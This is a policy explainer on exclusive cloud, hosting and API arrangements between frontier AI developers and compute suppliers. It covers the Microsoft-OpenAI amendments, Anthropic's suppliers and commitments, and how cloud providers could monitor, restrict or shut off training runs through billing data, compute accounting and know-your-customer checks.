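# Exclusive cloud and API deals as control points for overseeing frontier AI

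## What is a compute exclusivity arrangement, and when does it become a chokepoint?

A compute exclusivity arrangement is a contract under which only one company may supply the computing for an AI model, host the model, license it or resell it. Such contracts matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers train and run these models on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, and most rent at least some of those chips over a network from a few cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These providers can monitor how customers use the chips, limit their access or cut it off. Some researchers see this control as a practical way to enforce rules on AI, while competition authorities have been more suspicious of developers' dependence on cloud providers.

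The practical question is who could stop a frontier model tonight, and how. The developer, which trains the model and holds its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), can do this most directly by no longer answering requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company, which develops the Claude models, was disabling two models for all customers on the day the order arrived. The government had lifted the order by 30 June, according to a company notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. OpenAI has a central system for stopping models that are still inside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

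The host, the company whose machines run the model, could cut the power or the network connection. This would stop only the copies on its own machines, and its contract might forbid it from acting immediately. Anthropic rents computing from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and either side may end that agreement on 90 days' notice, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. That right to end the contract would not help anyone who needs a model stopped immediately. A government usually has to order one of these companies to act. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public, since anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

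### Four layers, and who can refuse whom

The supply chain behind a frontier model has four layers. The last is the sale of access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model without holding a copy of it.

| Layer | Who holds it | Whom they can refuse | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | Clouds and developers that want to buy or rent chips | Slows growth; chips already in place keep running |
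| Data centres and clouds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, SpaceX | Developers that want to train or run models | Stops work on those machines |
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Clouds that want to host or resell a model, and customers | Stops the model wherever the developer controls access |
| API sales | The developer, or a cloud that resells the model | Businesses and people who send requests | Cuts off that seller's customers |

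Few of these companies stay within one layer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus that the company runs its work on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Amazon and Google design two of these four chip families, and they also rent data centres to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs".

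Google's Gemini models are the extreme case, because Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains the models and sells access to them. Common ownership ties the developer to its computing supplier, as an exclusive contract would tie separate companies, and no independent cloud provider stands between the developer and its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating AI through the companies that supply computing. Its proposed rules would also cover computing that a company supplies to itself, since a developer could otherwise escape them by calling its use internal.

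A developer that sets up its own data centres still depends somewhat on other companies. Anthropic has begun to set up its own under the name Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, outside partners secure the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic pays them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic will depend less on cloud companies that compete with it and more on the partners that rent it the sites.

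### Forms of exclusivity

Exclusivity can apply to the computing hardware, the model or the right to sell the model. One contract often combines several of the forms below, and most of them have appeared in deals between Microsoft and OpenAI.

- A sole compute supplier is the only company from which a developer may rent computing. Azure held that position with OpenAI until January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).
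- A right of first refusal lets the developer go elsewhere, but only after the favoured supplier has declined to provide the capacity. Microsoft held such a right over OpenAI's new capacity for most of 2025.
- A sole API host is the only cloud on which the developer may run the API. OpenAI accepted this restriction in favour of Azure until April 2026, well after it had won the freedom to rent computing from others.
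- An exclusive licence allows one outside company, and no other, to use the model in its own products. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was of this kind; it runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive, as Microsoft (2026) announced.
- An exclusive reseller is the only outside company that may sell access to the model. Microsoft gave up that right over OpenAI's models in April 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.
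- Sole use of a site means that a supplier turns a whole data centre over to one tenant. Anthropic has had all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, since May 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its capacity at the equivalent of about 276,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The effect of an exclusivity term depends on which side it binds. While Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceX cannot rent it to anyone else, but Anthropic can still rent from other suppliers. A sole-supplier clause binds the developer instead. A right of first refusal also binds the developer, but how much it restricts them depends on the supplier's spare capacity, because a cloud provider with no machines to offer must let the developer rent elsewhere.

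It also matters which layer an exclusivity term covers. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud before the April 2026 amendment, while its API was still tied to Azure. Whether OpenAI was "exclusive to Microsoft" at that time therefore depended on the layer in question.

### To monitor, to restrict and to shut off

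A company at any of these layers may have three powers. Monitoring means learning who is using a model or a machine, how much and for what. Restricting means narrowing that use while the model keeps running, for example by refusing a customer, blocking a country or capping capacity. Shutting off means ending the service for everyone who receives it through that company.

Heim and colleagues would have cloud providers secure their data centres, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and enforce the rules. These roles cover all three powers. Keeping records and verifying customers are forms of monitoring, while enforcement includes restricting access, as when a provider refuses machines to an unlicensed developer, and shutting off a system that is running out of control. Airlines already do something similar for aviation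 regulators by keeping passenger records, checking identities and denying boarding.

The powers need separate names because a company can have one without the others. A cloud provider can probably tell from bills and basic hardware data that a customer is training a very large model. Heim and colleagues found that the provider cannot check details, such as what data the customer is training on, without access to the customer's code and data. The provider can still turn the machines off, so it may be able to stop a model while knowing little about what the model is doing.

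Monitoring can benefit suppliers as well as regulators. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs, and could use that knowledge to compete against it.

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, a well-known international relations paper, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish watching from blocking and examine how states turn economic networks into means of coercion. In their account, a network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because those are the most useful ones to reach, so a few nodes grow into hubs. Companies build hubs to save money or win customers, and states later discover that they can also use them for coercion.

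A state can read what passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others use of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that jurisdiction. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could both obtain information from SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, and have others cut off from it. The United States could also oblige companies at the internet's hubs to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that those companies exclude other countries.

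Farrell and Newman write about states, but the idea can extend to companies that control data centres, because Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it for any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. It is harder to apply to exclusive compute contracts, because Farrell and Newman distinguish the power of a hub from ordinary dependence between two parties, in which a buyer relies on one seller and has no substitute. An exclusive contract by itself creates only this two-party dependence. A cloud provider becomes a hub when many developers and customers run their work through it, whether or not any of them has signed an exclusive contract. A hub can therefore report to a regulator on much of the industry, while an exclusive host can report on one developer.

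### The test for a chokepoint

A company is a chokepoint for a model when those who depend on the company have no adequate alternative, the company is able to act, and it is either willing to act or can be required to.

Whether an alternative is adequate depends on how soon it is available and how much of it there is. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It ran short of computing, limited its customers' use, and then took over all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In such a shortage, the existence of other clouds is weak evidence that a developer has an alternative, because they may have no machines free. The developer's software also has to run on the alternative. Anthropic has a program that spreads its work across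 different chips and clouds, which it told investors took "years of significant investment" to build. A developer whose code runs on only one kind of chip would need time to move even if a rival cloud had machines free.

A holder's ability to act is partly physical and partly legal. Its willingness depends mostly on its interests, and a supplier usually has an interest in keeping the machines on. Under the agreements of spring 2026, for example, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. The words "or somebody can oblige it to" cover cases where the holder would rather not act. Anthropic, for example, disagreed with the June 2026 directive but complied.

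The SpaceX agreement is a good case for applying the test because Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison, who quoted the post, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition did not appear in the formal press release. A post on X is weak evidence of a contractual right, and the exit that SpaceX disclosed in its own filing requires 90 days' notice. Still, SpaceX owns the chips and could physically switch them off, and Musk has said he is willing to do so in some circumstances.

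This deal doesn't meet the condition that the customer has no alternative, because Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suddenly losing Colossus 1 would probably tighten limits for customers and delay research, but Claude would keep running elsewhere. SpaceX can therefore restrict Anthropic's work, perhaps severely, but cannot shut Claude off. If Anthropic had kept everything in Memphis, the same post would have been a threat to the whole company.

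### Exclusivity and concentration

Exclusivity in a contract is distinct from market concentration, in which a few firms hold most of the capacity. Either can occur without the other, though people often speak of them as one problem.

Anthropic's compute supply is concentrated but not exclusive. It has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and at least $389.9 billion of that, about four-fifths, goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic must pay much of this money however little computing it uses, so it could not easily walk away from any of the four. Even without an exclusivity clause, large minimum payments can produce lock-in, where switching costs too much for a customer who wants to leave.

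The lease of Colossus 1 shows the reverse. Anthropic has exclusive use of the whole site, but the deal made its supply less concentrated by adding a fourth large supplier to the three big clouds. A start-up that signed an exclusive contract with one of many small chip-rental firms would also have exclusivity without concentration. If that firm failed or turned hostile, the start-up would have to get out of its contract, but it could then rent from many others.

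Before January 2025, OpenAI was allowed only one cloud provider, and few others could have replaced it. Later amendments removed the exclusivity one term at a time, but they did not increase the number of companies that can host a frontier model at full scale. Azure is still OpenAI's primary cloud, and its products normally ship there first.

Forced openness can make a market more concentrated. SWIFT once refused membership to the French postal operator La Poste because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission held that SWIFT had a monopolistic position and must follow an open-access model. Farrell and Newman report that more institutions then joined and came to depend on SWIFT, which by 2016 served some 11,000 of them in more than 200 countries. By opening SWIFT to more members, the Commission enlarged the hub from which the United States and its allies could shut others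 out.

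## How exclusive are the deals between cloud providers and AI developers?

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic could run and sell their models through several clouds. OpenAI gained this option by renegotiating its Microsoft contract, which had once made Azure its only cloud. Anthropic spreads its work across many suppliers. Both companies still depend on a few very large firms for computing, and some of those firms own shares in them.

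### Microsoft and OpenAI up to October 2025

OpenAI first depended on Microsoft for money, starting with a $1 billion investment in 2019. By 2023 it also depended on Microsoft for computing power, because Azure was its exclusive cloud provider, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI could not train models, run them or sell access to them on another company's cloud. If Azure ran short of capacity, OpenAI had to wait or ask Microsoft for an exception.

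In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was replacing its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could turn to other providers for capacity that Microsoft declined to supply. Microsoft added that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build extra capacity, primarily for research and training. This wording suggests that OpenAI still needed permission to expand, and that the permission was mainly for developing models rather than serving customers. The change let OpenAI work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project. But GeekWire reported that Microsoft kept its exclusivity on OpenAI's API.

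In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Microsoft's investment turned into a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could now rent computing from any provider without asking Microsoft first. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which meant Microsoft would remain a major supplier.

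The API was still the main product that OpenAI could not move to another cloud without Microsoft's agreement. The one exception in the new terms was that OpenAI could serve US government national security customers on any cloud. The terms also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if the models met certain capability criteria. OpenAI listed this permission as new, so the earlier contract had probably restricted such releases.

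### Amazon's investment and the "stateless" API

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Under the deal, AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS. The Next Web saw an apparent tension between these terms and Microsoft's exclusive rights.

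Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the announcement that their contract had not changed. Microsoft said Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, including any stateless requests that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon.

A stateless API carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the customer's software has to send everything the model needs each time, including the earlier part of a conversation. A stateful service can store a conversation, files and the progress of a task, so that an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps) can continue where it stopped. Amazon was preparing to offer its customers a stateful product, the Stateful Runtime Environment.

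Amazon could therefore sell a service that retained context from a customer's earlier work, but any stateless call to an OpenAI model had to run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Under the joint statement, Frontier itself also stayed on Azure, although Amazon had become its exclusive outside distributor.

This boundary was hard to draw because a developer can build a stateful service from stateless requests by storing the conversation and resending it each time. Microsoft could have described such a product as the API it had exclusive rights to, with storage added, while Amazon could have described it as a new product. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to offer ordinary API access from Amazon's machines, and it could not give another company a licence like Microsoft's, which was still exclusive.

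### What the April 2026 amendment left in place

The companies removed the conflict on 27 April by letting OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. The Next Web interpreted this as OpenAI freeing itself to keep its promises to Amazon.

OpenAI still cannot normally launch a product on another cloud before Azure. The exception applies when Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities", in the odd wording of Microsoft and OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web paraphrased this with "or" in place of "and", which would make the exception much wider. Either way, the exception depends on what Microsoft is able or willing to support. The companies did not announce how long Azure's head start lasts. A few days would hardly affect a rival cloud, but a year would leave it selling old models.

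OpenAI will also pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, put the share at 20%. In February the companies said the arrangement covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. If it still does, Microsoft earns money when Amazon sells an OpenAI model but has no right to stop the sale.

The amendment also changed the role of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Under the earlier contract, some of the companies' obligations depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Next Web wrote that Microsoft would have decided this, but TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that the decision had belonged to OpenAI's board, and that from October 2025 an independent panel of experts would have to confirm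 it. OpenAI's announcement from that month mentions the panel, so TechRepublic is probably right.

From October 2025, OpenAI could not end its revenue payments to Microsoft simply by declaring that it had built AGI. Microsoft had also secured rights through 2032 that covered models developed after AGI. In April 2026 the companies made the payments independent of OpenAI's "technology progress", and The Next Web reported that the AGI clause was gone. A technical breakthrough can therefore no longer end the payments early.

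### OpenAI's models on other clouds

OpenAI now sells its models through both of Azure's main competitors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised them to AWS customers within weeks of the April amendment, and Amazon has added more OpenAI models and services since. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models.

Businesses will be able to pay for OpenAI's models on Google Cloud with money they have already committed to spend with Google, and they won't need a separate relationship with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026). This probably makes customers less likely to leave Google, since they have one less reason to open an account with another cloud. Mike Leone, an analyst whom Fried interviewed, expects clouds to compete more on how well they handle a company's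 data, governance and costs once they all sell the top models.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that Google Cloud first offered three OpenAI models only to invited businesses, which could use them for development and internal testing but not in live products. Pogorelec's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) also described a private preview. OpenAI and Google planned to open the service to all customers within weeks.

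OpenAI's spending has been slower to spread across cloud providers than its contracts. About 81% of its cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing what it sells) went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figure is a commentator's calculation and covers past spending, so the share may fall as OpenAI uses its larger contract with AWS. Still, it suggests that a developer can be free to leave a cloud for some time before it moves much of its work.

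### Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors and sellers

Anthropic has avoided having a sole supplier, but Microsoft, much like Amazon and Google, is its investor, customer and competitor. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

Cloud providers' shares in Anthropic give them little control over it. In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public. According to this *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a class of shares without ordinary voting rights belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses the majority of the board. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the shares began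 trading, describes the same arrangement. A partner's shares generally gain votes only when it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A supplier could therefore put much more pressure on Anthropic through its computing contracts than through its shares.

Amazon and Google also bring in much of Anthropic's revenue. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through their clouds, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). McEachran saw some progress in reducing Anthropic's dependence. The company does rely less on its largest customers, since two of them each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025 and none supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. But the share of revenue that came through cloud providers rose slightly, to 48%. If Amazon or Google fell out with Anthropic, the company could lose computing capacity and a route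 to its customers at the same time.

Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had less computing than its customers wanted and has underestimated its needs in the past, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable multi-year contracts. This was one of the two main reasons for its quarterly operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). A developer can stay free to change suppliers by signing short contracts, but the higher prices give it a strong reason to sign long ones.

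### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Reports of Anthropic's future computing bill range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion because the company kept signing contracts through the autumn and reporters counted different things. In its October prospectus, Anthropic published several overlapping figures but left the overall total blank. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic supplied its own total a week later, and that figure had grown slightly by the day its shares began trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

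| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases | Global Data Center Hub |
| 30 June | $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not yet started | Global Data Center Hub |
| After 30 June | About $245 billion | Minimum payments that new or amended contracts added | Global Data Center Hub |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud computing only | Kahn |
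| 26 October | $542–567 billion | Computing contracts, plus an estimate for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leases of chips | Kahn |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed as of and after 30 September | Rijo |
| 19 November | $900.9 billion | All committed infrastructure spending | EconoTimes |

The $900.9 billion is the best figure for Anthropic's total obligations, while Kahn's $475 billion better measures its dependence on cloud providers. Forlini's range includes $125–150 billion for computing on Google's TPUs, which Anthropic treats as an estimate and excludes from its table of commitments. Forlini dates the remaining $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but that is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's figures of only $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in unstarted leases at the end of 2025.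 Anthropic probably signed most of these contracts in 2026.

Anthropic's supply looks more concentrated when only its cloud commitments are counted. The $389.9 billion it has promised to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft makes up most of those commitments, but only about 43% of the $900.9 billion total that also includes chips and buildings Anthropic leases. The four companies' true share is probably higher, because some of those leases may be with them.

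No single supplier dominates Anthropic's deals. Anthropic had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud by early November, and its deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Earlier in the year, the investment firm InterCapital had listed the SpaceX commitment at no more than $45 billion. Within about six months, SpaceX went from a new supplier to one roughly on par with Google, by the stated value of their deals.

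### Anthropic's own data centres

The first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026. Anthropic commits to a building early and chooses the chips later, which is practical because its models do not depend on one kind of chip. Its partners include Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centres.

Anthropic's leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom run for five years, but some of its contracts for power and data centres run for twenty. Some of these contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it, and to cover fuel costs with no upper limit. Anthropic could replace the chips several times during a twenty-year contract, but it would find it much harder to leave the site.

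Anthropic disclosed that some of its cloud providers and chip partners have helped to fund or guarantee part of the construction under this plan. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A lender may attach conditions to its money, though it can't switch off a data centre as its operator can.

A regulator that relied on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to report large training runs could miss work at these sites unless its rules also covered firms such as Fluidstack.

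### Google and SpaceX own both models and machines

SpaceX, like Google, develops AI models, owns large data centres and rents computing to competitors. When computing is scarce, each can choose whether to use it for its own work or a customer's.

Google has a different degree of power over each of the main American developers. It can shut down its own Gemini models altogether. It can restrict Anthropic's Claude by withdrawing machines and ending sales through Google Cloud, though Claude would still run elsewhere. It can refuse to sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, who could then go to Azure, AWS or OpenAI itself. Google did not have this last power while Azure was the API's only host, and gained it when OpenAI's models came to Google Cloud.

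SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has rented all of its Colossus 1 data center to a rival. It evidently prefers the rent to using the site for its own models, although that could change if it needed more computing power.

Spending commitments do not show what share of the world's AI chips each company owns. Google does not need a contract to run Gemini on its own chips, so this computing doesn't appear in any customer's commitments. A count based on contracts therefore understates the position of companies that own both models and chips.

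### How much exclusivity is left?

The contracts governing where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can run now give cloud providers very few exclusive rights. Amazon is the only outside company that can distribute Frontier, which is one of OpenAI's many products. Azure gets OpenAI's products first, but other clouds can sell them afterwards. Neither right would let a cloud provider keep either developer's models off the market.

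Concentration has changed much less. OpenAI went from one cloud to three, and the two it added were already the largest sellers of Anthropic's models. A business unhappy with one cloud can now buy the same model from another, so each cloud has less power over any single model. But each cloud also handles more of the leading models than before. Even without exclusive contracts, Amazon and Google can each monitor or refuse customers of two competing developers.

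## What can a cloud provider see and stop on its own machines?

A cloud provider can probably notice and stop a very large training run on its own machines, even if it knows little about the model. It normally cannot find out how much computing the developer uses elsewhere.

### Four roles for cloud providers

Governments mostly rely on AI companies to report their own work. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to give regulators a second source of information, and to act when a customer breaks the rules. They propose four roles for providers, each requiring different data and powers. Some of these roles are much closer to current practice than others.

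Security requires control of the buildings, hardware and network. Providers already have guards, firewalls and systems that keep customers' work apart, and stricter versions of these could help stop thieves from copying a model's weights. The developer still has to manage its own staff accounts and software. Even if both do this well, Heim and colleagues expect them to keep out most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

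Providers would need to collect little new data to keep records, because they already log customers' usage for billing and maintenance. A regulator could use these logs to follow trends across the industry, or to trace who trained a model that later caused harm. Providers could report only the largest training runs as they happen, and hand over other records only when an authority has legal grounds to ask for them.

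Verification takes more work because it means comparing a customer's claims with what the provider can observe on its machines. For example, a developer might say it is training several small models, which could face lighter rules than one large model. The provider would then check whether the pattern of use fits that claim.

Enforcement requires control over the customer's account, which lets a provider refuse to supply machines until a developer proves that it has notified the government, slow a suspicious job, or close the account. Providers already routinely suspend customers. Stopping one model without disrupting the customer's other work is much harder, and Heim and colleagues considered it impossible unless the provider could observe the customer's code or data. A provider that only rents out machines might therefore have to stop much of a developer's work to stop one dangerous model.

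### What the bill reveals

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what they collect.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | How much computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
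| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but the work would probably run less efficiently |
| Activity inside the chips and their memory | Some providers do | The kind and amount of work, more precisely | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data, model settings | Normally no | Which model the customer is training, and on what | The provider has nothing to compare |

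In a frontier training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the outside internet. Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one test on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, it distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy.

That figure would probably be lower in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues pointed out that researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer. Nobody had systematically tested the method against customers who deliberately disguise their work, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an April engineering study that rates 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware.

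Heim and colleagues reply that disguising a training run is expensive. A developer could leave chips partly idle or use a less efficient algorithm, but on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the waste might cost more than obeying the rules. They also propose that providers ask customers what they are running and investigate when the software's classification is uncertain.

Providers largely can't see the purpose of a run. They promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they must to keep the machines running or obey the law. A provider could know that a customer had used 20,000 chips for three months without knowing whether the resulting model could help someone design a pathogen.

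### What encrypted computing changes

Confidential computing runs a customer's work in a sealed-off part of a chip that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. The host therefore sees less of the customer's work. This also protects the customer if a government orders the host to hand over data, because the host has no access to the sealed-off data.

The same technology could let customers prove more about their work. For example, the chip can produce signed evidence that a developer ran a particular safety test or left a particular dataset out of training. The regulator would learn only that fact, without seeing the model. Even with encryption, the provider can see how many chips the customer rents and how long it uses them, and can still turn them off.

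This kind of proof was not ready for frontier training when Ansari reviewed it in April. Confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet cover jobs that run across several processors, and frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support such jobs. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to infer secrets from its power use, which is a particular concern when the customer wants to keep the host out.

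### Counting the operations

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used without knowing what the customer did with it. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

FLOP = peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

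10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 20,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives the developer of such a model extra duties to assess risks and report serious incidents. If all the computing in this example went into one model, the developer would pass that threshold on the fifteenth day and finish at about six times that amount.

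The provider knows from its bills how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it may have to guess the utilisation. At 30% the total would be 4.7 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10^25. The total also depends on the number format, since an Nvidia H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. These estimates can be rough. Heim and colleagues wrote that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26.

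Errors of this size would not change the result for the developer with 20,000 chips, but they could change it for a developer close to the threshold. A provider can get a more accurate figure from counters inside the chips, or from the flow of data to and from their memory. It may need the customer's permission to collect these measurements.

Even a more precise count would not show how many models the customer trained. The same 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP could have gone into one large model, ten smaller ones, or answering users' questions. The total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single training run on those machines.

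### Knowing the customer

Banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity, a duty called know-your-customer, or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for cloud providers when customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggested first setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, which was then among the most advanced models and cost an estimated $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if training became more efficient or raise it if defences against the harms of AI improved.

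A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would check the customer's company registration, its directors and the people who ultimately control it, including anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was renting any of it to someone else. If a customer reached the threshold before the provider finished these checks, the provider would end the customer's access.

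Egan and Heim expect the scheme to affect very few customers, because most use far less computing than the threshold and the rest use far more. Orders for thousands of chips usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. The count would probably overstate the final training run, since developers also use computing for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate the total may be two to four times the final run. In the example with 20,000 chips, this would leave a final run of 1.6 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU threshold.

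Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, banks reported much more, but customers became more evasive. Some split their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring.

Identity checks would add little to the oversight of OpenAI or Anthropic, because their suppliers already know who they are. The checks would be more useful against a front company renting chips for someone else.

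### Several suppliers, several partial totals

When a developer rents from several providers, each sees only part of its total computing. If the developer in the example divided its computing equally among seven providers, each would count about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and none would see it pass the EU threshold. A developer may use several providers because it needs more capacity than one can offer, not because it wants to hide anything.

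Someone would have to combine the providers' records to find the total compute used to train a model. Adding up chip-hours would not be enough, because the developer might have trained a different model at each provider. The records would also have to show when each job ran, how fast it ran and how much data moved between sites, because these details could indicate whether the machines were working on the same model.

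Heim and colleagues doubt that many developers could hide a frontier run in this way. Each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times as much computing as the last. If a regulator set the threshold just above the size of current models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to take part. This argument is strong for a threshold near the frontier but weaker for the EU's lower one, as the example with seven providers shows. Still, a developer that split a much larger training run of 10^27 FLOP equally among four providers would exceed the EU threshold at each of them. Partial totals are therefore most likely to mislead regulators when a developer is close to a threshold or when the exact amount matters.

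Splitting one training run between distant sites is also technically difficult because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it is becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It was unclear whether these methods could keep up with frontier training.

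Competition law may stop providers from sharing information about their customers. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by a 2014 statement from the American competition authorities that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. They want similar guidance for computing. Providers could also use a form of encryption that lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the others.

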